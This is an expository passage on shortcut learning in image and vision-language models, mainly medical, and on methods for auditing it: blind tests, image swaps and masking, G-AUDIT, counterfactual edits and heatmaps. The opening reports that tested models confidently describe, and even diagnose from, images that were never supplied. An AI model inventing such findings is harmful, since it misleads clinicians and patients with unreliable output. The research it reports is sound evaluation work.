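In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested leading models of late 2025 without images and found that they often did not mention the missing picture. The team wrote 200 questions in 20 categories about images that did not exist, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants described visual details without expressing doubt in more than 60% of cases on average. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

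The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, with a prompt that falsely stated that an image was attached. It reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than normal findings. If an upload fails in a clinic, a model could therefore report a serious illness without having received an image.

Asadi and colleagues then gave four models the questions of six benchmarks without the pictures. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. For three of the benchmarks, the published counts allow a direct comparison of accuracy with and without images:

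| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5%, blind 43.8% | 63.5%, blind 44.9% | 68.8%, blind 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5%, blind 43.9% | 65.9%, blind 49.2% | 77.8%, blind 37.9% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 76.0%, blind 47.9% | 68.0%, blind 49.6% | 81.0%, blind 44.6% |

The paper claims that blind accuracy exceeded the improvement from adding images in every case. By these counts, that is not true for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two benchmarks, where images added 36.7 and 39.9 points. The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images also includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 70% of the time with images could keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random without them.

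The MMMU-Pro scores are still striking because its designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. Such filters may miss questions partly because of how the prompt is worded. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 categories and rose in five. They suggest that a model answering as if an image were present uses cues that it ignores when told to guess, but they say they have not identified the mechanism. Models may also answer some questions from memory without the image, since the benchmarks are public and may have entered the training data.

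In one experiment, a text-only model with three billion parameters, trained on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, outperformed all the leading vision-language models on held-out questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The held-out questions shared the patterns of the training questions, so anyone judging by held-out accuracy alone would have wrongly concluded that this model was the best in the comparison at reading X-rays.

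#### How luck affects a cleaned benchmark

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23% to 26% of each benchmark. The share removed does not measure how many questions have a cue in the text, because models can also guess correctly by chance. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions.

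Removing the questions that models answered correctly without the image also distorts scores on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA with images, below the 20% expected from guessing among its five options. A model that gave the same answers with and without the image would score zero, because the cleaning would have removed every question it got right. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

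### A shortcut the data permit and a shortcut the model uses

High blind accuracy shows that a benchmark can be solved without the images, but not that a given model ignores them when it has them. The text-only model that beat the radiologists shows that ReXVQA's questions contain strong cues, but a vision-language model might reach the same answers by examining the X-rays. Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images.

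Low blind accuracy also doesn't rule out every shortcut. A model may still rely on a cue inside the image, such as a tag that one hospital prints on its X-rays. Attribute audits of medical datasets can check for such a cue if someone has recorded it. A model may also rely on a cue that works only in combination with the text. Suppose half the questions ask "Is the heart enlarged?" and half ask "Is the heart of normal size?", and that X-rays of enlarged hearts usually carry the tag. Neither the question nor the tag reveals the answer alone, but a model that combines them can usually answer correctly without examining the heart. Testers of agent benchmarks face the same limits when they train a predictor on a suspected cue alone.

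In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on medical multiple-choice questions with parts of the input removed, and also edited cues to see whether the models relied on them. Averaged over 13 configurations of open models, accuracy was 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When GPT-5.4 rewrote the options to remove this difference while keeping the correct answer the same, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average.

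After the rewrite, the models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. This pattern fits reliance on option length better than a general increase in difficulty. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled rewrites medically valid, so faulty edits probably explain only a small part of the drop.

#### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

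*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use the image by keeping a yes-or-no question fixed, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and replacing the X-ray with another patient's. A correct answer must stay the same if the new patient has the same label for that finding (an invariance relation) and must change if the label is the opposite (a dependence relation). An ideal reader would change 0% of its correct answers in the first case and 100% in the second.

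| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

The data contain the same cues for every model in the table, but the models used the images to very different degrees. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when a new X-ray had the same label as when it had the opposite label, so its answers depended on the image but did not track the finding. These two models had almost the same accuracy, and both scored below the text-only model. The top three models used the image, but they left about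 half of their originally correct answers unchanged when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct.

A blind test cannot establish whether a model uses the image, even when testers run it on the model they care about. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-32B repeated 64.3% of its correct answers about findings. Substituting an X-ray with the opposite label changed 48.4% of the same set of correct answers. These shares add up to 112.7%, so the model repeated at least 12.7% of its correct answers without an image but changed them when given the opposite-label X-ray. Those answers depended on the image when one was present, even though the model could also give them without it.

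Blind accuracy also depends on how a model responds when it has no useful image. Gemma-4-26B refused to answer questions about findings when given no X-ray. When shown a photograph of a cat, it usually refused, and it said "no" whenever it did answer. Its correct "no" answers would be weak evidence of how it reads real X-rays.

Further training can also change how much a model relies on images. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes medical models trained with RLVR, which rewards answers a verifier accepts. The version trained with images had the highest accuracy, 58.8%, but the lowest image-sensitivity score. On one benchmark, the correct image lowered the accuracy of a version trained on text.

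### Hiding the finding in the X-ray

Swapping the whole X-ray changes the hospital tag along with the disease, so a model that relied on the tag could satisfy both relations. A more specific test keeps the X-ray and hides only the region that shows the disease. This is a partial-input test within the image. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used this kind of masking on classifiers of chest X-rays and eye images.

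Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026), in *SHOVIR*, applied it to models that write whole radiology reports. Common scores for such reports measure how closely the wording or the list of findings matches a radiologist's report. A model can do well on these by mentioning findings that are common or that often occur together. SHOVIR combines two collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR, in which boxes mark the location of each finding. The researchers cover selected boxes, have the model write a new report, and compare it with the report on the original X-ray. They distinguish two failures:

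- In a *direct shortcut*, the report still mentions a finding after its box has disappeared from view. This breaks a dependence relation.
- In a *contextual shortcut*, the report stops mentioning a visible finding when the researchers cover other diseases in the same X-ray. This breaks an invariance relation.

Shortcut behaviour varied widely among the eight models and between the two collections. The models whose reports scored best on the usual metrics were not necessarily those whose statements depended most on the marked regions.

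Lotfinia and colleagues provide figures for a similar test with yes-or-no questions. On 452 X-rays with a marked finding, they blacked out the marked region. As a control, they blacked out a region of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position in the chest. The table also includes a classifier that receives only the image:

| System | Correct answers changed, marked region hidden | Correct answers changed, control region hidden |
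|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Hiding the marked region had a larger effect than hiding the control region, so the models use the marked region to some extent. The difference was only about four points for Qwen3-VL-32B. All the systems still reported the finding in most cases after the mask covered it.

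The image-only classifier never sees the question, so a cue in the text cannot explain its answers, and a blind test would find nothing wrong with it. Yet it kept almost 94% of its correct answers with the marked region hidden. It may rely on other features of the image that go with the disease, or the disease may be visible outside the marked region. In 176 of the 452 cases, the radiologists had marked more than one region for the finding and the mask covered only one. Restricting the test to X-rays with a single marked region raised the share of correct answers lost only to 7.4%, but even in those X-rays the disease can extend beyond the marked region.

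*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) also uses a control region of equal size, and reports that hiding the relevant region lowered the probability of the original answer much more than hiding the control region.

Some researchers erase a finding from a medical image by digitally painting healthy-looking tissue over it instead of covering it with a black box. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), two human readers checked 32 images edited this way. They still reported a finding in 35 of 64 readings (55%), far above the 10% limit set in advance. They may have seen traces of the erased finding or another abnormality. If traces remained, a model that still reports the finding may be reading the image correctly, but the audit would count its answer as a shortcut.

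## Medical images and cues that auditors can name

Hospitals often record a patient's age, the scanner and the results of other tests alongside an image. Auditors can use these records to test for a suspected cue without hiding any part of the image. In a 2026 *Nature Biomedical Engineering* study, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues at the University of Warwick used this approach on models that predict *biomarkers* from microscope images of tumour tissue. Biomarkers are molecular features, such as gene mutations, that guide treatment. The team analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers.

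*AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the University of Warwick's announcement of the study, reports that the models were just over 80% accurate on certain tasks, compared with about 75% for tumour grade alone. Pathologists already assign this grade when they look at the tissue, so on those tasks the models were only about five percentage points more accurate than information the hospital already had.

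The comparison with grade shows how well one attribute predicts the biomarker, but a model might score 80% without using that attribute. The researchers therefore also tested the models within subgroups in which a suspected cue did not vary, such as high-grade breast cancers, and accuracy fell substantially.

### Why subgroups expose the cue

The announcement's main example is BRAF, a gene whose mutations are associated with cancer. In colorectal cancer, these mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which errors build up in repetitive stretches of the tumour's DNA. Tumours without it are called stable. MSI tumours tend to have a recognisable appearance, so a model can learn to predict a BRAF mutation whenever a tumour looks like it has MSI.

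The table uses an invented example to show what happens to such a model's AUROC. The model recognises MSI perfectly but uses no other information about BRAF. The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the mutation higher than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Group | BRAF mutated | Not mutated | Model's AUROC for BRAF |
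|---|---|---|---|
| MSI tumours | 75 | 75 | 0.50 |
| Stable tumours | 51 | 799 | 0.50 |
| All tumours | 126 | 874 | 0.75 |

The model gives every tumour within a group the same score, so its scores don't separate mutated tumours from the rest of the group. The 0.75 across all tumours comes entirely from the difference between the groups.

Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, found a milder version of this pattern in a real model. The model had an AUROC of 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF mutations. Among patients with stable tumours, its AUROCs for the mutations studied were only 0.60 to 0.70. It tended to give MSI tumours a high BRAF score even when they had no BRAF mutation, and stable tumours a low score even when they had one. For KRAS, a gene whose mutations are less common in MSI tumours, the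 errors were reversed. Leaving MSI out of the training labels, which doesn't remove its appearance from the images, hardly changed the results for BRAF, with an AUROC of 0.82 instead of 0.83 in one group of patients.

The Warwick researchers call this a shortcut, while Gustav and colleagues describe the appearance of MSI as "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", because BRAF-mutated and MSI tumours share real features, such as mucus. Which description fits depends on how a hospital uses the model. If the hospital only needs to decide which tumours to send for genetic tests first, a model that finds many BRAF mutations by detecting MSI may be good enough. A doctor who already knows the patient's MSI status learns much less from the model, and should judge it by its performance among patients with the same MSI status.

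A fall in accuracy within subgroups does not prove a shortcut either. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that subgroups can differ in other ways that affect accuracy. For example, if BRAF mutations produce mucus and most MSI tumours already contain it, even a model that relies on the mutation's own effects will do worse among MSI tumours. Subgroups can also be very small. Gustav and colleagues had 39 patients with a stable tumour and a BRAF mutation, and only three with a stable tumour and a BMPR2 mutation.

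### When the score must not depend on the scanner

In stratification, an auditor holds the suspected cue fixed and measures accuracy. An auditor can also hold the diagnosis fixed and check whether the model's scores vary with the cue, which is a statistical form of the invariance relation.

Suppose two hospitals use different scanners that leave different traces in the images. Ideally, an auditor would scan every patient on both and require the model to give both images the same score. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model that would pass this test *counterfactually invariant*. If X(z) is the image that scanner z would have produced of a patient, the model f must satisfy f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two scanners z and z′.

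Hospitals rarely scan a patient twice for this purpose, but Veitch and colleagues proved that an invariant model must also satisfy a condition that auditors can check in ordinary records. If the disease Y affects the image X, and not the other way round, then

f(X) ⟂ Z | Y.

Here ⟂ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar means "given", so among patients with the same diagnosis, the scores must have the same distribution on every scanner Z. Fairness researchers call this condition *equalized odds* when Z is an attribute such as sex or race.

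In this invented example, 600 of the 1,000 patients on scanner A have the disease, but only 100 of the 1,000 on scanner B do. The figures that follow are mean scores.

| Patients | Model that ignores the scanner: A | B | Model that uses the scanner: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Without the disease | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

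The second model breaks the relation because it gives patients with the same diagnosis scores that are 0.25 higher on scanner A. If the scores of patients with the disease have a standard deviation of 0.2, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.04. The auditor has to hold the diagnosis fixed because even the first model gives higher scores on scanner A overall, as the last row shows, since more of the patients there are ill.

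The relation requires the whole distribution to match, not just the mean. A model breaks it if it gives every ill patient 0.8 on one scanner but gives half of them 0.6 and half 1.0 on the other, even though the mean is 0.8 on both.

#### Conditions for the test

The right test depends on what causes what. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting a product review's "helpful" votes from its text, where the text affects the label. Suppose the reviewer's sentiment should not matter, but books attract both happier reviewers and more votes. An invariant model's score must then be independent of sentiment, f(X) ⟂ Z, without holding the votes fixed. If sentiment and votes are instead linked only because of how the reviews were selected, the condition is again f(X) ⟂ Z | Y, provided that the link is purely spurious. The two conditions usually can't both hold. An auditor who applied the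 first condition to the scanner example would wrongly fail the model that ignores the scanner.

Passing the test does not prove that a model ignores the scanner, because the test compares groups and invariance is about each patient. Suppose a model gives men with the disease a score of 0.9 on scanner A and 0.5 on scanner B, and gives women with the disease 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B. If each scanner has equal numbers of men and women with the disease, the score distributions for these patients are identical across scanners, yet changing the scanner would change each patient's score by 0.4. Veitch and colleagues add that the data may lack some values of Z, such as a third scanner, or that the analysis may omit a common cause of Z and X.

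Disease severity can be such a common cause, and it can make a good model fail the audit. Suppose a model ignores the scanner and gives severe cases a score of 0.95 and mild ones 0.65. If 70% of the ill patients on scanner A are severe cases, because that hospital treats the sickest people, their mean score is 0.86. If 20% are severe on scanner B, the mean there is 0.71. The auditor sees a gap of 0.15 between the scanners, even though the model ignores the scanner. Severity can also hide a model's reliance on the scanner if the scanner that raises the scores has the milder cases. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis and severity solves both problems, but only if someone has recorded the severity.

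The test fails completely when each diagnosis comes from only one scanner. If every ill patient was scanned on scanner A and every healthy one on scanner B, no two patients have the same diagnosis but different scanners. With no pairs to compare, every model satisfies the relation, including one that uses only the scanner's traces. An auditor can still use such data by editing the images to create the missing combinations.

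### Ranking the suspects with G-AUDIT

Hospital records may contain dozens of attributes, and auditors need to decide which to test first. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, developed a method called G-AUDIT that ranks them by two measures:

- *Utility* is how much an attribute A tells about the label Y. It is based on the mutual information, MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known.
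- *Detectability* is how well a network can read the attribute from the image. A model for diagnosis usually receives only the image, so it can't use an attribute that leaves no trace there.

An attribute has to score high on both to be a likely shortcut. The researchers scale utility so that it is 1 when the attribute determines the label. For a yes-or-no attribute in balanced data, a utility of 0.05 means that the attribute and label agree in about 63% of cases. In the cow and camel example, the background agrees with the label in 95% of cases, so its utility would be about 0.71.

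#### What it found in images of skin lesions

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions, which they sorted into malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
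| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes have nothing to do with the patient. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that they stand in for the camera or the clinic. The network could detect an image's original height from traces that remained after the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed all three attributes.

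To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark of varying utility to images and trained models on them. They then tested the models on images in which the mark always pointed to the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of the top attributes, the AUROC dropped by about 0.2. This estimates the worst case, in which the cue is perfectly visible and reverses completely.

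Skin colour was easier to predict from the images than age, but it was unrelated to the label in this collection, so using it as a shortcut would not have improved a model's predictions. A model could still be less accurate for patients with dark skin for other reasons, such as having too few of them in the training data.

The ranking applies only to the dataset it comes from. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (*Data AUDIT*, 2023) used an earlier version of the method on HAM10000, a collection of skin images from two sites. They found that the source of the data was the greatest concern, followed by skin colour and the presence of a ruler in the picture.

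#### Reading an attribute that isn't there

Detectability is hard to measure when an attribute correlates with the diagnosis, because a network can predict the attribute without detecting it in the image. Pavlak and colleagues gave each image a made-up attribute that correlated with malignancy but left the images unchanged. Networks could still predict the attribute much better than chance, because they could recognise malignant lesions and infer the attribute from them. Similarly, a network that recognises cows could guess "grass" for a photograph with the background removed.

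Pavlak and colleagues solved this by counting only the information about the attribute that the diagnosis does not already supply. With this correction, the invisible attribute had a detectability near zero. They also tested 36 combinations of planted marks and bias strengths. The method found the marks in 32, and the other four involved mild image compression that had almost no effect on the trained models.

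The correction can understate detectability when cue and label are closely linked. Measured detectability fell as utility rose. In the extreme case, the diagnosis determines the attribute, so the image adds no further information about it, and even a mark that anyone can see gets a detectability of zero. Auditors should therefore not dismiss an attribute with very high utility just because its measured detectability is low.

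G-AUDIT examines the data and not a particular model, so it identifies possible shortcuts that still need to be tested. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate feature, because a real symptom can have high utility and high detectability too. Drenkow and colleagues leave that distinction to people who know the field.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

If a network can predict age or race from an X-ray, that information is available in the image. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) asked whether a diagnostic model uses such information harmfully. Age is a difficult case because it affects the risk of many diseases, so some use of it may be justified. The researchers therefore counted the use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving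 its performance.

Their main experiment used chest X-rays to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The method has four steps:

1. Give the network a second task, predicting the patient's age, and vary the weight of that task in training. A positive weight makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes it encode age less.
2. Train many versions. Brown and colleagues used 25 weights and five random seeds for each, which gave 125 models.
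3. For each version, measure how accurately a simple predictor can read age from the network's internal state, and how much the error rates for effusion vary with age.
4. Test whether the versions that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

The researchers measured unfairness by how much two rates change with age: how often the model detects effusion in patients who have it, and how often it reports effusion in patients who don't. If these rates vary with age, the model's yes-or-no answers break the independence relation, with age in place of the scanner. The method starts from this broken relation and tests whether the model's encoding of age is the cause.

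They repeated the experiment after removing some patients from the training data to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion. The table shows the correlation between the error in predicting age and the unfairness. A negative value means that models that encode age less are fairer.

| Training data | Mean age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
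| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | approximately none | 0.116 (not significant) |

The method correctly found a weak shortcut in the original data, a strong one in the biased data and none in the balanced data. Judging by the usual score, average AUROC, would have suggested that the biased data had the weaker shortcut, since the score was higher there (0.901) than for the original data (0.882).

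The experiment also shows that models can encode age equally well but rely on it to very different degrees. Among models from which age could be read equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, Brown and colleagues found that performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of the patient's age after training on the balanced data and 47% after training on the biased data. An auditor who measured only encoding would have rated the two groups the same.

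Combining several detectors gives more reliable evidence that a model encodes a cue, but it does not show that the model relies on that cue. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) applies up to 12 methods to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent an image inside a model. On artificial data without a shortcut, three methods raised false alarms, but requiring at least seven to agree eliminated them. Only five methods detected a weak planted signal, so the same rule would have missed it.

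#### Unfair models without a detected shortcut

In a second test, Brown and colleagues looked at race and the diagnosis of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, with a correlation of 0.469. In some versions, reducing the shortcut made the model fairer than the original without lowering its accuracy.

Their third test was on acne. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. But the correlation between age encoding and unfairness was −0.177 (p = 0.075), and the researchers concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the performance differences. Other causes are possible. For example, acne may look different in older patients, or the data may include too few of them.

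That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the correlation for acne is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, and both have a margin of error of roughly 0.2. The evidence is consistent with a weak shortcut in both cases or in neither.

Shortcut testing also requires the training data and enough computing power to train a model many times, so outsiders can't use it on a finished product. The result describes a training procedure and doesn't measure the size of the effect in any one model. Brown and colleagues treated disease as either present or absent, and they note that severity may also correlate with age and lead to other shortcuts.

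### Adding and removing pacemakers

An auditor who has only the finished model can test it by changing the image. SHOVIR hides the disease and checks whether the model's report still mentions it, while Weng and colleagues change a suspected cue and leave the disease in place. The cues they change include pacemakers in X-rays of enlarged hearts and chest drains in X-rays of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Both devices are treatments, so they are more common in patients with the disease.

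FastDiME uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures. It adds some noise to an X-ray and removes it step by step. At each step, a classifier for pacemakers steers the image towards "no pacemaker" or "pacemaker", while another term keeps it close to the original. A mask limits the changes to the small region where they matter most. The auditor then gives both images to the model under test and compares the scores to test an invariance relation.

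To check the method, the researchers trained classifiers for enlarged hearts on three sets of X-rays, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker. The 50% set was balanced, so the pacemaker gave no information about the disease.

| Patients with an enlarged heart who had a pacemaker | AUROC, test data with the same bias | AUROC, balanced test data | Average size of score change after the edit |
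|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

The worst model ranked first on test data with the same bias, with a nearly perfect score. The edits correctly ranked the models by how much they relied on the pacemaker. The corresponding score changes were 0.13, 0.07 and 0.03 for chest drains, and 0.19, 0.10 and 0.09 for rulers in pictures of skin lesions.

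The balanced model's score still changed by 0.12 on average in size, although the pacemaker was not predictive in its training data. These changes mostly cancelled out. Its average signed changes from removing and adding a pacemaker were close to zero, at 0.01 and 0.02, so the edits evidently disturbed its scores at random, as the ragged edges around a pasted cow might. For the most biased model, removing a pacemaker lowered the score by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. The 75% model's changes were only slightly larger in size than the balanced model's, at 0.15 compared with 0.12, but removing a pacemaker lowered its score by 0.14 on average, which is clear evidence that it relied on the pacemaker. Auditors should therefore report the average signed change as well as the average size of the changes.

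Image edits can separate two cues that occur together. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to carry a certain text marker, removing only the pacemaker shows whether the model relied on the pacemaker or the marker, provided that the edit changes nothing else. A poor score on balanced data does not distinguish between the two.

That condition is the method's main weakness. An image generator can learn the same bias as the model under test. If most patients with pacemakers in its training data have large hearts, it may shrink the heart while removing the pacemaker. The audit would then raise a false alarm, as it can with faulty text edits. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease and used the mask to limit the changes. They acknowledge that some edits still alter more than the cue. The mask also suits small objects better than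 scanner traces, which may cover the whole image.

### What another hospital's data add

*External validation* tests a model on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. It can expose cues that come from the way one hospital works, without anyone having to name them. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, lists many differences between hospitals, including stains, scanners, image compression and patient mix. It cites mutation classifiers that did worse on another hospital's cases than on cases from the public collection they were trained on.

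Such a drop can have several causes. The new images may be blurrier, the patients may be harder to diagnose, or the labels may mean something different. Hospitals use several laboratory tests for MSI, and these sometimes disagree. The review describes a case in which a model's lower agreement with one test may have reflected a real difference between tests rather than a failure of the model.

A steady score is also weak evidence, because hospitals can share a bias. Gustav and colleagues trained their model on 731 patients from three cohorts and tested it on 645 patients from two others, where it predicted BRAF mutations with an AUROC of 0.78. BRAF mutations were associated with MSI in these patients too, so the score looked good, and the weakness appeared only when the researchers split them by MSI status.

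Treatments can create the same problem. Doctors in many hospitals treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh note in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) that popular X-ray collections often contain images taken after treatment, and that models trained on them are less accurate for patients who have not yet been treated. Suppose that 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain in both the old and the new hospital. A model that only recognises drains would find 80% of the cases in each hospital but miss all the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

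External data are therefore most useful when auditors know how they were compiled. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises comparing the test data with the patients for whom a hospital will use the model. It also warns against hidden correlations within the test data. Diagnoses may differ between age groups, for instance, but the share of images from each scanner should not. Checking this requires every hospital to record the same details, but Boland and colleagues observe that hospitals do so inconsistently. If nobody noted which patients already had a drain, an auditor would have to find the drains in the images before testing whether the model relies on them.

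## Image classifiers whose cue nobody has named

In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that an image classifier labeled pictures "horse" because of a photographer's copyright tag in the corner. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list this among popular examples of the Clever Hans effect. A relation audit would have caught this shortcut only if someone had thought to erase the tag.

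In other methods, a program first searches for whatever the model responds to, and a person then judges whether it should matter.

### How heatmaps exposed the tag

An *attribution heatmap* colours each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the model's answer. In the simplest version, if s(x) is the score for "horse" and x_i is the brightness of pixel i, the pixel's attribution is the size of ∂s/∂x_i, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) instead passes the score back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it, until the whole score has reached the pixels.

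Each heatmap explains only one answer, so someone looking through thousands of them may dismiss an occasional bright corner as unimportant. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes LRP heatmaps for many pictures, shrinks them and groups similar ones for a person to inspect. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag in the same corner, their heatmaps form a separate group, which makes the bright corner easy to notice.

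SpRAy needs no conflicting cases because it uses heatmaps of the image regions that influence the model's predictions, rather than the model's errors. It works best when the cue stays in the same place across images. A tag that appeared in different places, or a colour cast over the whole image, would leave no common pattern in the heatmaps. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with data in which very few images lacked the cue.

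### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Explanation methods have revealed the horse tag and similar cues, such as the snow that one classifier used to recognise wolves. These few successes don't show how often a method misses a cue or reports one that the model doesn't use. To measure this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted cues in the training data (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022).

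The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays, and told dog breeds apart. Each planted cue went with one class. One cue was the hospital tag "MGH", pasted onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The others were vertical stripes and a blurred background.

To confirm that a model relied on a cue c that went with class j, they computed a *spurious score*:

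SC = P(the model answers j after someone adds c, given that it did not answer j before).

This is the violation rate of an invariance relation, since adding a hospital tag must not change a child's bone age. Models with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue. Models with scores below 0.1 for all three cues and all classes counted as normal. Adebayo and his co-authors thus used a relation to establish the truth and then graded three kinds of explanation against it:

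- *Feature attribution* produces heatmaps. They tested four methods.
- *Concept activation*, in a version called TCAV, needs example pictures of a concept, such as tags. It finds the direction in the model's internal state that separates them from other pictures. Its score is the share of pictures of a class for which a small step in that direction would make the class more likely.
- *Training-point ranking* lists the training pictures that most influenced a given answer, so that a person can see what they have in common.

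#### Heatmaps that highlight an ignored tag

The table shows how closely the heatmaps for tagged pictures resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity index is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones.

| Heatmap method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, normal model | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
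| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether the model relied on it or ignored it. On the dog pictures, the heatmaps for the two cases were almost indistinguishable, and the gradient maps came closer to the ideal for the normal model. The tag's sharp edges and strong contrast may be enough to make it stand out in a heatmap. An examiner therefore can't conclude from a highlighted tag that the model relies on it.

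To test whether heatmaps reveal an unknown cue, Adebayo and colleagues assumed that the examiner has only pictures without the tag. On such pictures, they compared the heatmaps of normal models with those of models that rely on the tag, reasoning that an examiner would not notice a problem if the maps were similar. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag. On their own scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ. The conclusion still seems right, because an examiner has no normal model to compare with, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture.

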